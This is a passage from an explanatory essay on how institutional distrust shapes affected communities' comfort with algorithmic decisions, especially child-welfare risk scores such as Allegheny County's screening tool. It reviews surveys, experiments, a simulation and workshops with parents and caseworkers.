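# Why communities distrust algorithmic decision-making, and how trust in institutions shapes comfort with algorithms

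## Algorithmic decisions, trust and comfort: the basic ideas

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule, score or prediction to make a decision about a person, or to help an official make one. Judges use it to set bail, welfare offices to choose whose benefits to check, employers to sort applicants, and lenders to set loan terms. The affected communities are the people subject to these decisions or likely to be, such as families under investigation or claimants (people who currently receive a welfare benefit). Many of them are uneasy about the practice. One explanation is that their unease has at least as much to do with the institution as with the software. On this view, a family that expects a child protection agency to treat it badly expects no better when the agency uses an algorithm. Testing this explanation requires distinguishing between trust, comfort and acceptance,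 because a person can have one without the others.

### A call to a child-abuse hotline

Much of the research concerns child protection in the United States. Each year, agencies there respond to four million calls alleging maltreatment, involving about a tenth of the country's children. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with social workers who used a risk score, the workers have only minutes to decide what to do.

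Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on such calls since August 2016. The tool is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses administrative records to score people or cases for the likelihood of a bad outcome. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the procedure in some detail.

Suppose a teacher calls to report that two siblings keep coming to school hungry and unwashed. If the teacher had alleged physical abuse, state law would have required the county to investigate, regardless of any algorithmic score. For lesser allegations like this one, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017, the county may investigate or dismiss. The call screener checks the teacher's account, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and matches the names against the county's data warehouse,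 which includes child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and birth records. The software then gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

The screener sees one score for the whole referral. In a worked example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), one child scores 12 and the other 16, and the screen shows 16. At 16, the screener and a supervisor decide for themselves whether to investigate. At 18 or above, if any child in the home is under 16 years old, the words "high-risk protocol" replace the number and the form defaults to an investigation. At 12 or below, if every child is at least seven years old, the form defaults to dismissal. Supervisors can override either default. The first version of the tool, in use until November 2018, had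 only the default to investigation, and supervisors regularly overrode it, sending only 61 percent of the supposedly mandatory cases to investigation. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

People can easily overrate a high score. In Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool, a child with the top score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of removal within two years, so most such children would stay at home. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of that county's meetings on 207 reports, some of which the teams discussed with the score in front of them. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and changed a decision because of a high score only twice. So a person still decides, at least in these two counties,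 though families may not be able to tell.

### What the family learns, and where it can object

Federal rules require the state to tell a person under investigation for child abuse or neglect what the allegation is at the first contact, however that contact happens, according to *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Notification of Allegations*, from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF). In Allegheny County, however, neither the family nor its lawyer may know the algorithm's score. *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (Associated Press, 2022) quotes a family lawyer who said that many people do not know the tool exists. The lawyer recalled a judge who demanded a family's score, but the county resisted, arguing that the number might influence the proceedings. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, also said that parents who knew their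 scores might stop seeking help when they need it. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, who were testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's, planned to share scores with families, and a manager there called it "unethical" not to.

Parents get a formal chance to object after the investigation is over. Pennsylvania gives an agency 60 days from the report to assess it and decide whether to "accept the family for services", according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *The Use of Safety and Risk Assessment in Child Protection Cases*. The agency must then send written notice and an explanation within seven days, and the parent has 45 days from the mailing of that notice to appeal, under the statute in Justia's *Appeals with respect to general protective services* (2023). This procedure lets parents appeal the acceptance for services, but not the score that may have prompted the investigation.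 The investigators who assessed the family never saw that score, and a parent who suspects it played a part has no number to dispute.

Correcting the underlying records offers families only partial recourse. The county points out that scores change as the data change, and that reports its investigators judged unfounded drop out of the system after one year and 120 days. But some of the predictors record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), objected in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) that such predictors "offer no means of recourse for families marked by these indicators". The objection seems right at least for the jail records, because those predictors will always count a parent who has been jailed there once.

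### The systems around the score

The hotline is one part of a larger arrangement that includes reporting laws, family courts and foster care. "Social and economic systems" means arrangements of this kind, through which institutions hand out protection, punishment, money and opportunity, such as child protection, welfare benefits, police and courts, housing, hiring and credit. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) report in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* that public agencies use or consider predictive algorithms to decide where to send police, whom to house, how to educate children and who should get unemployment benefits. Private companies make most hiring and credit decisions, and an applicant can sometimes try another employer or bank, but a family cannot choose another child protection agency.

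Institutional trust is the belief that a body such as a government, agency, court or company acts as the public may rightly expect. In the hotline case, trust already matters in the choice of what to predict. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the county's technical papers describe it as the likelihood of removal from home. Removal, unlike harm, is ordered by a court. The county defends using it on the grounds that it is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge makes the decision and the parents, child and county all have lawyers. This may persuade someone who trusts the family courts, but to someone who doesn't, the score predicts what an unfair system will do, and making it more accurate would not resolve that objection.

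### Trust, comfort and acceptance

Most definitions of trust in machines come from research on how people trust one another. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, find three elements in these definitions: the person who trusts is vulnerable to a bad outcome, the person expects a good one, and trust is an attitude, so it need not show in behaviour. In their example, a doctor proposes a treatment to a seriously ill patient. The patient may trust the doctor but refuse because the treatment costs too much, or distrust the doctor but accept because there is no alternative. If the illness were mild and the treatment harmless, the patient would have little to lose, so the attitude would be confidence rather than trust.

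Similarly, a mother's compliance with an investigator is not evidence of trust. She may let the investigator in and answer every question because she believes she has no choice.

A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Allegheny County confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years a technical fault sometimes gave workers the wrong scores. A screener who trusted every score in that period trusted some that did not deserve it. People can also withhold trust that is deserved, as when a patient knows that a doctor is highly qualified but still cannot bring himself to rely on her.

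Comfort is how at ease a person says they are with a given use of an algorithm. It differs from trust in the algorithm's accuracy and from consent to its use. Perceived fairness is a judgement about the decision or how an institution reached it. A father could think it fair that the county applies one formula to every household and still be deeply uncomfortable that the formula includes his old jail record. Acceptance usually means willingness to use a system, so the term suits the screener better than the family, who do not use the system. For affected people, acceptance is closer to supporting a policy or merely tolerating it.

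Researchers and officials do not always keep these ideas separate. Mitchell Pham, as chair of the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, defined trust as being comfortable while vulnerable to the consequences of someone else's actions, which makes comfort part of trust. The council's own workshops show why the distinctions might be useful. A participant in a session with disabled people trusted algorithms "absolutely", comparing them to a fancy calculator, but did not necessarily trust the criteria that people put into them. This person could answer yes to the survey question "do you trust algorithms?", and the objection would go unrecorded. Participants in the same session also reported more trust in an algorithm for admitting immigrants than in one for allocating surgery, and one explained that the immigration decisions would not affect them directly. This hardly counts as trust under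 the three-part test, because the speaker had nothing at stake.

### Why studies of trust are hard to compare

Vereschak and colleagues arrived at their three elements by reviewing experiments. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, screened 5,026 papers and kept 83 that reported results on people's trust in an AI system that helped them make a decision. Only 22 of the 83 defined trust, and those 22 used 11 different definitions. All 11 treated trust as an attitude and eight mentioned positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability.

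Comparing results across studies of trust is risky because the studies may measure different things. Suppose two laboratories test whether an on-screen explanation raises trust in a risk score. One asks participants how much they trust the score and finds an increase. The other counts how often participants follow the score and finds no change. They could both be right, since the first measured an attitude and the second a behaviour, but an average of their results would describe neither. If participants in either study had nothing to lose from a bad decision, that study may have measured confidence rather than trust.

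We can learn little about affected communities from these experiments, because in about 94 percent of them the participant played the user of the system, the equivalent of the call screener. This is partly because the review included only studies where the participant made the final decision, so there may be other research on the people affected. Vereschak and colleagues prefer a definition of trust from the researchers Lee and See: an attitude that an agent will achieve the individual's goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. A screener who wants to find children in danger can trust a tool in that sense. A family under investigation is vulnerable, but the tool is not there to achieve the family's goals. Institutional trust fits the family's position better, since a parent can believe that a court acts properly even when it rules against them.

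The wider literature on public opinion also uses terms loosely. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust are often used as synonyms. The word "trust" and its equivalents appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on trust. They also note that trust in a diagnostic AI may come from trust in the health system around it. This is an example of trust transfer, in which trust or distrust carries over from an institution to a tool it uses, or from the tool back to the institution.

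### Four kinds of perceived justice

In work on organisations in 2001, the management researcher Jason Colquitt distinguished four parts of perceived fairness. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used them to study child welfare algorithms in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (2020).

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an institution reaches a decision, as distinct from the outcome. In the hotline case, a family might think it fair that one formula covers everybody and that a supervisor can overrule it. But the highest-scoring child determines what the screener sees about the whole household, and the family has no say before the decision. The choice of records matters too. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who did the analysis for the ACLU with HRDAG, point out that the county has no records of privately paid health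 care, so its data contain less about better-off families. Participatory design, in which the people a system affects share in the design decisions, is one proposed remedy for such complaints. Perceived representation, a related but separate concept, is the feeling that those who research or build a system include, understand or speak for people like oneself.

Distributive justice is the perceived fairness of outcomes, which here means who is investigated and what follows. Using records from 2010 to 2014, Gerchick and colleagues estimated that the tool would have labelled about 33 percent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 percent of other households. An agency and a family can also judge the same result differently. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised trial on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors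 who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The agency has grounds to call that a success, but a parent of one of the additional children in care may call it an injustice, and it is the parent's view that counts as perceived justice.

Informational justice concerns whether an institution adequately explains and justifies its decision. Allegheny families are told the allegation but not the score. Even a willing screener might struggle to explain the score. The county's 2024 summary cites interviews in which screeners did not know which data the model used or how it weighted them.

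Interpersonal justice is the extent to which officials treat people with dignity and respect. Gerchick and colleagues describe a visit in which a worker searches the cupboards and the fridge, then asks to inspect the children undressed and without the parent in the room. Because a worker does all of this, a more accurate algorithm would not make it less humiliating for the families who still get the visit.

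Improving one kind of justice can damage another. Larimer County favors disclosing the score because it would give families more information. Yet participants in Chouldechova's child welfare workshops heard a threat in the statement that mothers like this one have a one-in-five chance of losing their child, even though they approved of offering home visits to young mothers.

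## How distrust of an institution could reach its algorithms

People who distrust an institution often distrust its algorithms too, for several possible reasons. A mother in Allegheny County, for example, might distrust both the child protection agency and its risk score. She may distrust the score because it belongs to the agency, or she may have had no strong view of the agency until she heard that it scores families. An earlier investigation that went badly may have made her distrust both. Or she may object to anyone using a formula to make decisions about her children, because a formula can't account for them as individuals. Her neighbour may distrust the agency just as much but still want it to use the formula, because he thinks the caseworkers are prejudiced.

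The right remedy depends on what the mother objects to. A better model won't win her over if she objects to the agency, and reforming the agency may not help much if she objects to the formula. Each explanation makes predictions that can be tested.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the institution carries over to its tool | People rate the same algorithm lower when an institution they distrust runs it | Changing who runs the algorithm makes no difference |
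| The tool lowers trust in the institution | Trust in the institution falls after people learn that it uses an algorithm | Trust stays the same, or fell before anyone knew about the algorithm |
| Past mistreatment causes both kinds of distrust | The link between them disappears among people with similar histories | The link is just as strong among people with similar histories |
| People object to the algorithm itself | Opinions change when the algorithm changes, at trusted and distrusted institutions alike | People accept an opaque formula from an institution they trust and reject it from one they don't |
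| Distrust of officials makes an algorithm attractive | The people who most distrust officials are the keenest on replacing them with an algorithm | Those people like the algorithm no better than anyone else does |

More than one of these could be true, even of the same person.

### Carry-over or a common cause

Most people cannot check an algorithm for themselves, so they may judge it by the institution behind it. Harper and Weber (2023) draw on the "recreancy theorem" in *Fiduciary Responsibility*. The theorem holds that the public is more likely to support automated decisions if the institutions administering them meet their fiduciary responsibility, roughly their duty to the people who rely on them. Biały and colleagues cite research that found that trust transfers between local government, political leaders and the AI systems governments use.

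Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in the summer of 2023. About 66 percent had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. Those with high general trust in the system had more than four times the odds of trusting it with AI as those with low trust. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had about a third lower odds than others. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

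These figures come from a single statistical model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The link between trust in the system and trust in its AI remained large with past mistreatment held constant, which is evidence that mistreatment isn't the whole explanation. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a yes-or-no measure of discrimination leaves out how often it happened and how bad it was. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Institutional Trust*, a 2025 conference abstract, argues more broadly that research on how people perceive algorithms has ignored their experiences with institutions.

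The survey is weaker evidence that distrust of an institution carries over to its algorithms than the odds suggest. Its question about whether people trust their health system to use AI responsibly partly measures whether they trust the health system itself. People who don't would probably answer no whatever they thought of AI. A better test would describe the same algorithm to everyone and change only the name of the institution that runs it.

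### When the tool does the damage

Using algorithms could also make people trust an institution less than they used to. Purves and Davis (2022), in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, connect opaque algorithms with a loss of public trust in the courts and police that use them. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* (2025) raises a similar concern that AI could reduce patients' trust in hospitals and insurers, especially if the system puts cutting costs or raising revenue ahead of patients' health.

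In the health care case, patients treat the algorithm as evidence of what the institution cares about. A patient who already suspected the hospital of putting money first will take the algorithm as confirmation, so it is hard to tell whether the algorithm caused the distrust or existing distrust carried over to it. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure trust before and after people learn of the tool, or tell only a random half of them about it. In Allegheny County, many people reportedly don't know the tool exists, so it can't explain all of the distrust of the agency.

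### Objections to the algorithm itself

Some evidence suggests that people care a lot about what an algorithm does. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants judged different kinds of algorithm for setting bail. With other factors set aside, the kind of algorithm explained about 17 percent of the variation in how much participants trusted it, while political leaning explained about 2 percent, so left and right mostly agreed. But political leaning is a poor measure of trust in the courts, and people who distrust the courts may still have rated every version lower.

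In a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), which Biały and colleagues review, people consistently regarded fully autonomous decisions by AI in public administration as illegitimate, but they were more accepting when the AI supported a human decision-maker. Both arrangements were in public administration, so distrust of government alone can't explain the difference.

It is not always clear, though, what counts as a feature of the algorithm. An algorithm may be opaque because its mathematics is too complicated to follow, or because someone has chosen to keep it secret. A parent who complains that Allegheny County keeps the scores secret is objecting to the agency's decision, even if a survey records the complaint as an objection to the algorithm.

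### When distrust of people favours the machine

Lee and Rich (2021), in *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, examined whether distrust of human decision-makers carries over to machines or leads people to prefer them. They measured medical mistrust in 187 Black and white Americans, with questions such as whether doctors have the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind. A week later, participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to either a physician or an AI for cancer screening, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Among people with low mistrust, average trust was 5.78 for the physician and 4.98 for the AI. Among people with high mistrust, it was 5.01 for the physician and 4.66 for the AI, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

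Neither explanation, in its simple form, predicts this result. The AI's rating dropped slightly, but it should have dropped as far as the physician's if mistrust carried over in full, and risen if mistrust made AI attractive. The sample is also too small to show that the two groups differ in how they compare physicians with AI. Judging by the standard errors, the true gap between the physician and AI ratings among high-mistrust participants could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.9, which includes the 0.8 found in the low-mistrust group.

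Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, most of them with relatively high mistrust. Three interviewees, two of them Black, thought doctors were biased against Black patients and that AI might avoid the problem. Six others, all of them Black, feared that the AI would be biased too, and one wanted to know "who they tested this stuff on". So distrust of the medical system seems to push some people towards AI and others away from it, and these effects can offset each other in an average.

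Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, tried to produce the effect in an experiment. They asked 1,060 Black and white Americans to imagine being severely short of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and to rate whether they would choose a hospital where a doctor decides who gets priority or one where an algorithm does, from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). About half, chosen at random, first read that Black people made up 33 percent of Chicago's population but 72 percent of its COVID-19 deaths, and that some evidence suggested white doctors under-diagnosed Black patients. Reading this raised the average rating from 2.02 to 3.09 among Black participants and from 2.06 to 2.40 among white participants.

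Because participants were randomly assigned to read the passage, this is good evidence that doubts about doctors can make an algorithm more appealing. Even so, the Black participants who read it ended up close to indifferent, at the middle of the scale. The passage also blamed doctors without mentioning that an algorithm might be biased too, a possibility the interviewees in Lee and Rich's study had thought of themselves. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) found a similar effect in seven experiments with 961 people when participants attributed inequality to external causes.

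People may prefer an algorithm for reasons other than distrust of people. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), over 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for a decision about redistribution, but worries about human bias did not drive the choice. Distrust did predict a turn to AI in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), where 55 Colombian students chose whom they would consult in 30 situations. Those with less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. But that setting may be very different from a public agency, because a family can't ignore an investigation the way a student can ignore a chatbot's advice.

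Amrute and colleagues observe in *Trust Issues* that a person may turn to a digital tool because an institution treated them poorly, yet "the physical institution retains its power". Someone who prefers an algorithm's score to a caseworker's judgment still depends on the agency that chose the model and the records. People who distrust an institution would therefore probably prefer its algorithm mainly when they blame individual officials, and distrust the algorithm too when they blame the whole institution. In most of the studies above, researchers did not ask participants which of the two they blamed.

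In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They distinguish a "stewardship pathway", where people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, from a "substitution pathway", where people welcome it as an alternative to humans they distrust. In two of their three groups of countries, people who thought institutions competent and honest were more favourable to AI. But in a model of the whole sample, confidence in government was sometimes associated with less favourable views of AI. The data cannot separate the two pathways, because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace a particular institution.

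### Is the distrust a mistake?

All five explanations concern causes of distrust, and a cause can be a good or bad reason. Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the reasons at length, starting with the political theorist Russell Hardin's view that I trust you when your interests include mine to some extent, in particular because you want our relationship to continue. The people who build or buy algorithms often have different interests from the people affected. Facebook, for example, profits from engagement, including outrage, and its instructions to users put hiding an offensive post or unfollowing its author ahead of reporting it. Child protection arguably fits Hardin's account even less well, because Facebook needs its users to come back, while a child protection agency can keep investigating a family that doesn't trust it at all.

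The other sources of distrust on their list include:

- faulty data, and poor proxies, such as treating a call to child protective services as a sign that a child is in danger
- tools that drift from one use to another, as when officials use software meant to find detainees who need extra support on release to decide on the release itself
- loss of privacy
- the lack of any way to check a prediction about one person's future at the time it is made
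- past discrimination and exploitation
- the lack of any real role for affected people in choosing the data or challenging the results.

An informed person could have most of these reasons for distrusting an algorithm, so the account mainly treats distrust as a reasonable judgment. Dwork and Minow say that distrust, and the vigilance it inspires, "may itself protect against exploitation". They conclude that "Trust must be earned", and their remedies are mostly for institutions to carry out, such as independent audits, ways to correct errors, and the kind of regulation that helped the public come to trust X-rays.

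They accept that distrust can be mistaken. They call it "corrosive", and warn that regulators can stoke fear by exaggerating risks and that disclosure can add to misunderstanding where people are already suspicious. But they offer no test for telling mistaken distrust from justified distrust. This matters for an experiment they cite, in which letting people give feedback to an algorithmic system lowered their trust in it, perhaps because they saw how inaccurate it was. If so, the participants had learned something true, and an agency that only wanted more trust would have done better not to let them give feedback.

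One of the listed reasons also applies to human decisions, since nobody can check a caseworker's prediction in advance either. The essay is an argument rather than a study, so it doesn't measure how many people distrust AI for each reason. Diverging interests fit the carry-over explanation, past betrayals fit the common-cause explanation, and faulty data and unexplained results fit objections to the algorithm itself. The essay hardly covers people who, like the neighbour, would prefer the formula.

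### A simulated village that can refuse

*Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) presents a computer model in which distrust of an institution affects how well its algorithm works, and the algorithm's decisions affect trust in turn. An aid organisation offers a product such as solar panels or cook stoves to a community of 15 households over 25 rounds. A program learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) how to divide the budget. It scores higher for reaching more households, serving them well and leaving money unspent, and a number between 0 and 1 sets how much the unspent money counts.

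Each household has a trust level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of accepting what the organisation offers. After every round, trust changes by this rule:

new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness)

Benefit is the average quality of what the household has received so far. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, for the household and its neighbours. It equals 1 when they have all received the same. If a household had a trust level of 0.6, a benefit of 0.1 and a fairness of 0.9, its trust level would fall to 0.43.

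The program came in three versions. The trust-unaware version ignored trust. The trust-aware version was given each household's starting trust and the rule above. The learned-trust version was given the rule but had to estimate trust from which households accepted and which refused. No version earned points for trust itself; trust affected the score only because a household that refused got no benefit.

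When saving counted for most of the score, the program could score well by giving almost nothing to anybody, and trust fell. When saving and service counted equally, the trust-aware version helped the organisation in communities that started with low or middling trust, but it did not make the allocation fairer or raise trust. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the program skipped households that distrusted the organisation, which would give them a better reason to distrust it. In high-trust communities, the trust-aware version improved fairness and trust but lowered the organisation's score.

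The learned-trust version beat the trust-unaware one on fairness and trust in most settings, but again left the organisation worse off. Its cautious estimates may have kept it from giving everything to one or two households. Balepur and colleagues also tried penalising the organisation when it served fewer than half the households. The penalty raised fairness and trust when saving had a low or equal weight, but lowered both when saving had the most weight, because the program then handed out a small amount unevenly.

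"More trust" is only relative here. The whole budget is 1, so the average benefit across 15 households can't exceed about 0.07. Under the rule, this means average trust can't end above about 0.25, however high it began. A community where everyone gets the same tiny benefit ends near 0.2 because equal benefits count as perfectly fair, however small they are, though real villagers might disagree.

The simulation can't show how people behave, because its households follow a set rule. Balepur and colleagues assigned the starting trust at random and chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.5 themselves. They know of no data on each person's trust in a body that serves them, and they plan interviews to check whether the rule is realistic. The model also can't be used to decide between the five explanations. It assumes from the start that people refuse help from an organisation they distrust and that poor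 service lowers trust, and the rule would work the same way if a clerk divided the budget by hand. It also relies on refusals to reveal distrust. A household can turn down a stove, but a family may let an investigator in because it sees no choice, and such a program would then count it as trusting the agency.

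## What affected people said in workshops and interviews

In the simulated village, a formula lowers households' trust. To learn why real people distrust algorithms, researchers have mostly gathered small groups, described an algorithm to them and recorded the conversation. Most of these sessions took place before chatbots made AI familiar, so the participants had risk scores, search engines and crime maps in mind.

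### An offer of help that sounded like a threat

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) makes the most direct claim that distrust of an institution makes people less comfortable with its algorithms. The researchers held workshops with 83 people, including families in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. A summary of the same name by Toi Āria, a New Zealand design group that took part, says the workshops were held in the United States in 2018. *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, a project page from CSDA, an Auckland research centre, describes participants from the child welfare systems of both the United States and New Zealand.

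Brown and colleagues concluded that general distrust of the existing system "contributes significantly" to low comfort with algorithmic decision-making. This finding summarizes what people said, so "significantly" does not refer to statistical significance.

Participants discussed scenarios about how an agency might design and use a predictive risk model. In the scenario about young mothers, they welcomed the home visits but took the stated one-in-five chance of losing a child as a threat. According to Chouldechova, they found a four-in-five chance more threatening and were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool.

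Participants' reactions probably depended partly on who was describing the risk. A child protection agency that tells a mother her chance of losing her child may itself start the removal, whereas a doctor who tells a patient she has a one-in-five chance of dying isn't the source of the danger. Participants weren't objecting to the help, since the home visit is the same in every version. The size of the risk can't fully explain their reactions either, because even at one in five, most such mothers would keep their children.

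This makes Brown and colleagues' recommendations of greater transparency and better communication harder to apply than they sound. Judging by this scenario, an agency would be less welcome if it told young mothers about its statistical tool. It might get a warmer reception by keeping quiet, but only until the mothers found out. Participants were reacting to what the agency tells the mother, so their responses don't show whether they would have accepted a tool that nobody mentioned.

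Later papers emphasise different parts of the study. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) attributes the discomfort to decisions built around families' deficits, which perpetuated bias and added to distrust. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites the study as evidence that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses. Both descriptions fit the young-mothers scenario, where participants liked the service but disliked the reasoning behind it.

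The main finding also groups together people who may distrust different things. A caseworker who says she distrusts "the existing system" could mean her managers or the courts, while a parent could mean the caseworker.

### Parents and workers who would rather not have the tool

Stapleton and colleagues asked whether agencies should use predictive risk models at all, which Brown and colleagues had not asked. They ran seven workshops over Zoom with 35 people. Fourteen were parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked in child welfare or studied child social work, with some overlap. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, and only two knew much about the technology. Two workshops were for affected parents alone, to reduce the risk of conflict with people who might hold power over them.

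Each session began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and a 20-minute exercise in which participants wrote down ideas for changing the models or the system. Only one of the three discussion questions mentioned the models. The other two were about what an ideal system for protecting children would try to achieve and what its workers and interventions would look like, so participants had plenty of opportunity to criticise the agencies themselves.

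Most participants opposed the models. They thought that agencies punish families they ought to support, and they expected a risk score to make this worse. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and an agency then investigated her and took her child. She thought a model would add an "extra layer", so that parents would have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. A caseworker said that in California a mother on welfare with one or a few children got $300 to $400 a month, whereas foster parents in her county got at least $1,000. If she is right that families lack money, predicting more accurately which children will enter foster care won't provide it.

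Participants also disagreed with the developers about what the data mean. The models treat earlier reports about a family as a sign of risk, but a former foster child who now runs a private agency said that six open cases show six times when the child welfare agency failed to help. Past cases could predict removal very well even if they record that agency's failures.

Some objections had less to do with the agency. One parent thought it was unfair to judge her by how many of her neighbours had had a child welfare case. She could make the same complaint about a formula used by an agency she trusted. Workers worried that if a child died after they had disagreed with the tool, people could point to the score and blame them for ignoring it.

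Participants answered nearly the same short survey before and after the workshop. Twenty-six did not trust the child welfare system to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Of the 32 who answered a question about predictive tools, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Stapleton and colleagues say the workshops hardly changed anybody's answers, and most participants said their own views had hardly changed.

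The appendix, however, reports that 19 people moved from neutral to "disagree" or "strongly disagree" on whether the tools would improve outcomes. They seem to be the same 19 who make up the majority against. The published split has only eight neutral answers, so it can't come from the first survey, when at least 19 people must have been neutral. If it comes from the second survey, and the 19 isn't a misprint, then nobody disagreed at the start and all 19 came to disagree within 90 minutes. Answers about trust in the system, and about whether the tools could make decisions more equitable, stayed the same.

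This would fit the idea that distrust of an agency carries over to its tools. People arrived with a settled view of the agency and formed a view of its tool once they heard what the tool did. But a one-sided discussion could have produced the same change, and there was no comparison group. The researchers tried not to judge participants' answers, but they left each group's written comments in a shared document for later groups to read, so the seven workshops were not independent tests of opinion.

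### What they would do instead

To reduce hurried and biased decisions, participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops proposed more careful hiring, better training and supervision, smaller caseloads, higher pay and decisions by teams. They also wanted changes to the laws on who must report suspected abuse. Several would have given the money for predictive models directly to families, and one mother pointed out that what agencies spend on developers could pay for housing. Supporters who argue that a model is better than the alternatives are often comparing it with a paper checklist or no tool at all, rather than with changes like these.

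Participants disagreed about checklists. Some thought that existing paper assessments would make workers less reliant on hunches. Others said that workers manipulate these forms to get the answer they want, and one caseworker admitted to regularly overriding the form to make a response more urgent. Asking participants only to choose between a model and the status quo would have missed most of what they wanted. None of the workshops tested the proposals, so we can't tell from them whether the low-tech options work better.

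Participants also suggested using the data to analyze the agencies themselves, to see which workers, foster homes and services do harm, or to build a tool to help teachers and other mandated reporters recognize when *not* to call the hotline. Some suggested using a model to find families who need money or childcare, though participants also feared that help connected to the agency would bring more surveillance. An administrator suggested replacing the label "high risk" with "high need", but others said any label from a model would make them uncomfortable.

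A few participants' views suggest that distrust of the agency doesn't always carry over to its predictive tools. In one workshop, all four participants were child welfare workers who agreed that abolishing the child welfare system would be best, but two of them would have kept the tools anyway. A parent in another workshop wanted a reformed agency with no predictive models. An official who licenses services thought that a model with the right data could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

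Stapleton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Brown and colleagues. Stapleton's participants wanted rules on how agencies can use the models, evaluations of the effects on families, and a greater say in the decisions. They did not ask for more transparency about the models. The two groups of participants may have differed, but the researchers also asked them different questions. Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model and asked about design choices, so their participants had less opportunity to reject the whole project.

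Recruitment probably affected the findings too. Stapleton and colleagues found 13 people through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates, and the rest through professional contacts who passed the invitation on. Both are good ways to reach people who know the system well, as well as its critics. The study included few former foster children or adoptees and nobody under 18. Some people in these groups might think that an agency intervened too late in their own case, a complaint that parents under investigation are unlikely to make.

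### Hearing about the algorithm for the first time

Many affected people have no opinion of an algorithm because they don't know about it. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, draws on interviews with 13 parents in New York City. Only two knew that the city's child welfare agency uses algorithms. Kassy, a 25-year-old student, was one of those who didn't know. In 2023, three months after giving birth, she went to a police station to report an assault by her child's father, and the visit brought her and her son into the child welfare system. When she heard about the algorithms during the interview, she said the agency knows "how to make a human feel inhumane".

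Kassy had only just learned that the agency had an algorithm, so her distrust of the agency can't have come from it. She interpreted the news based on how the agency had already treated her. The essay includes only 13 parents, so it can't be used to estimate how many New Yorkers know about these systems.

Woodruff, Fox and colleagues found something similar with private companies in *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018). They held five workshops with 44 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area between July and September 2016. Two workshops were for people without a degree whose household income was below a living wage, one was for Black women, one for Black or mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic or Latino participants. Each workshop lasted five hours, and the researchers later interviewed 11 participants who had seemed especially engaged.

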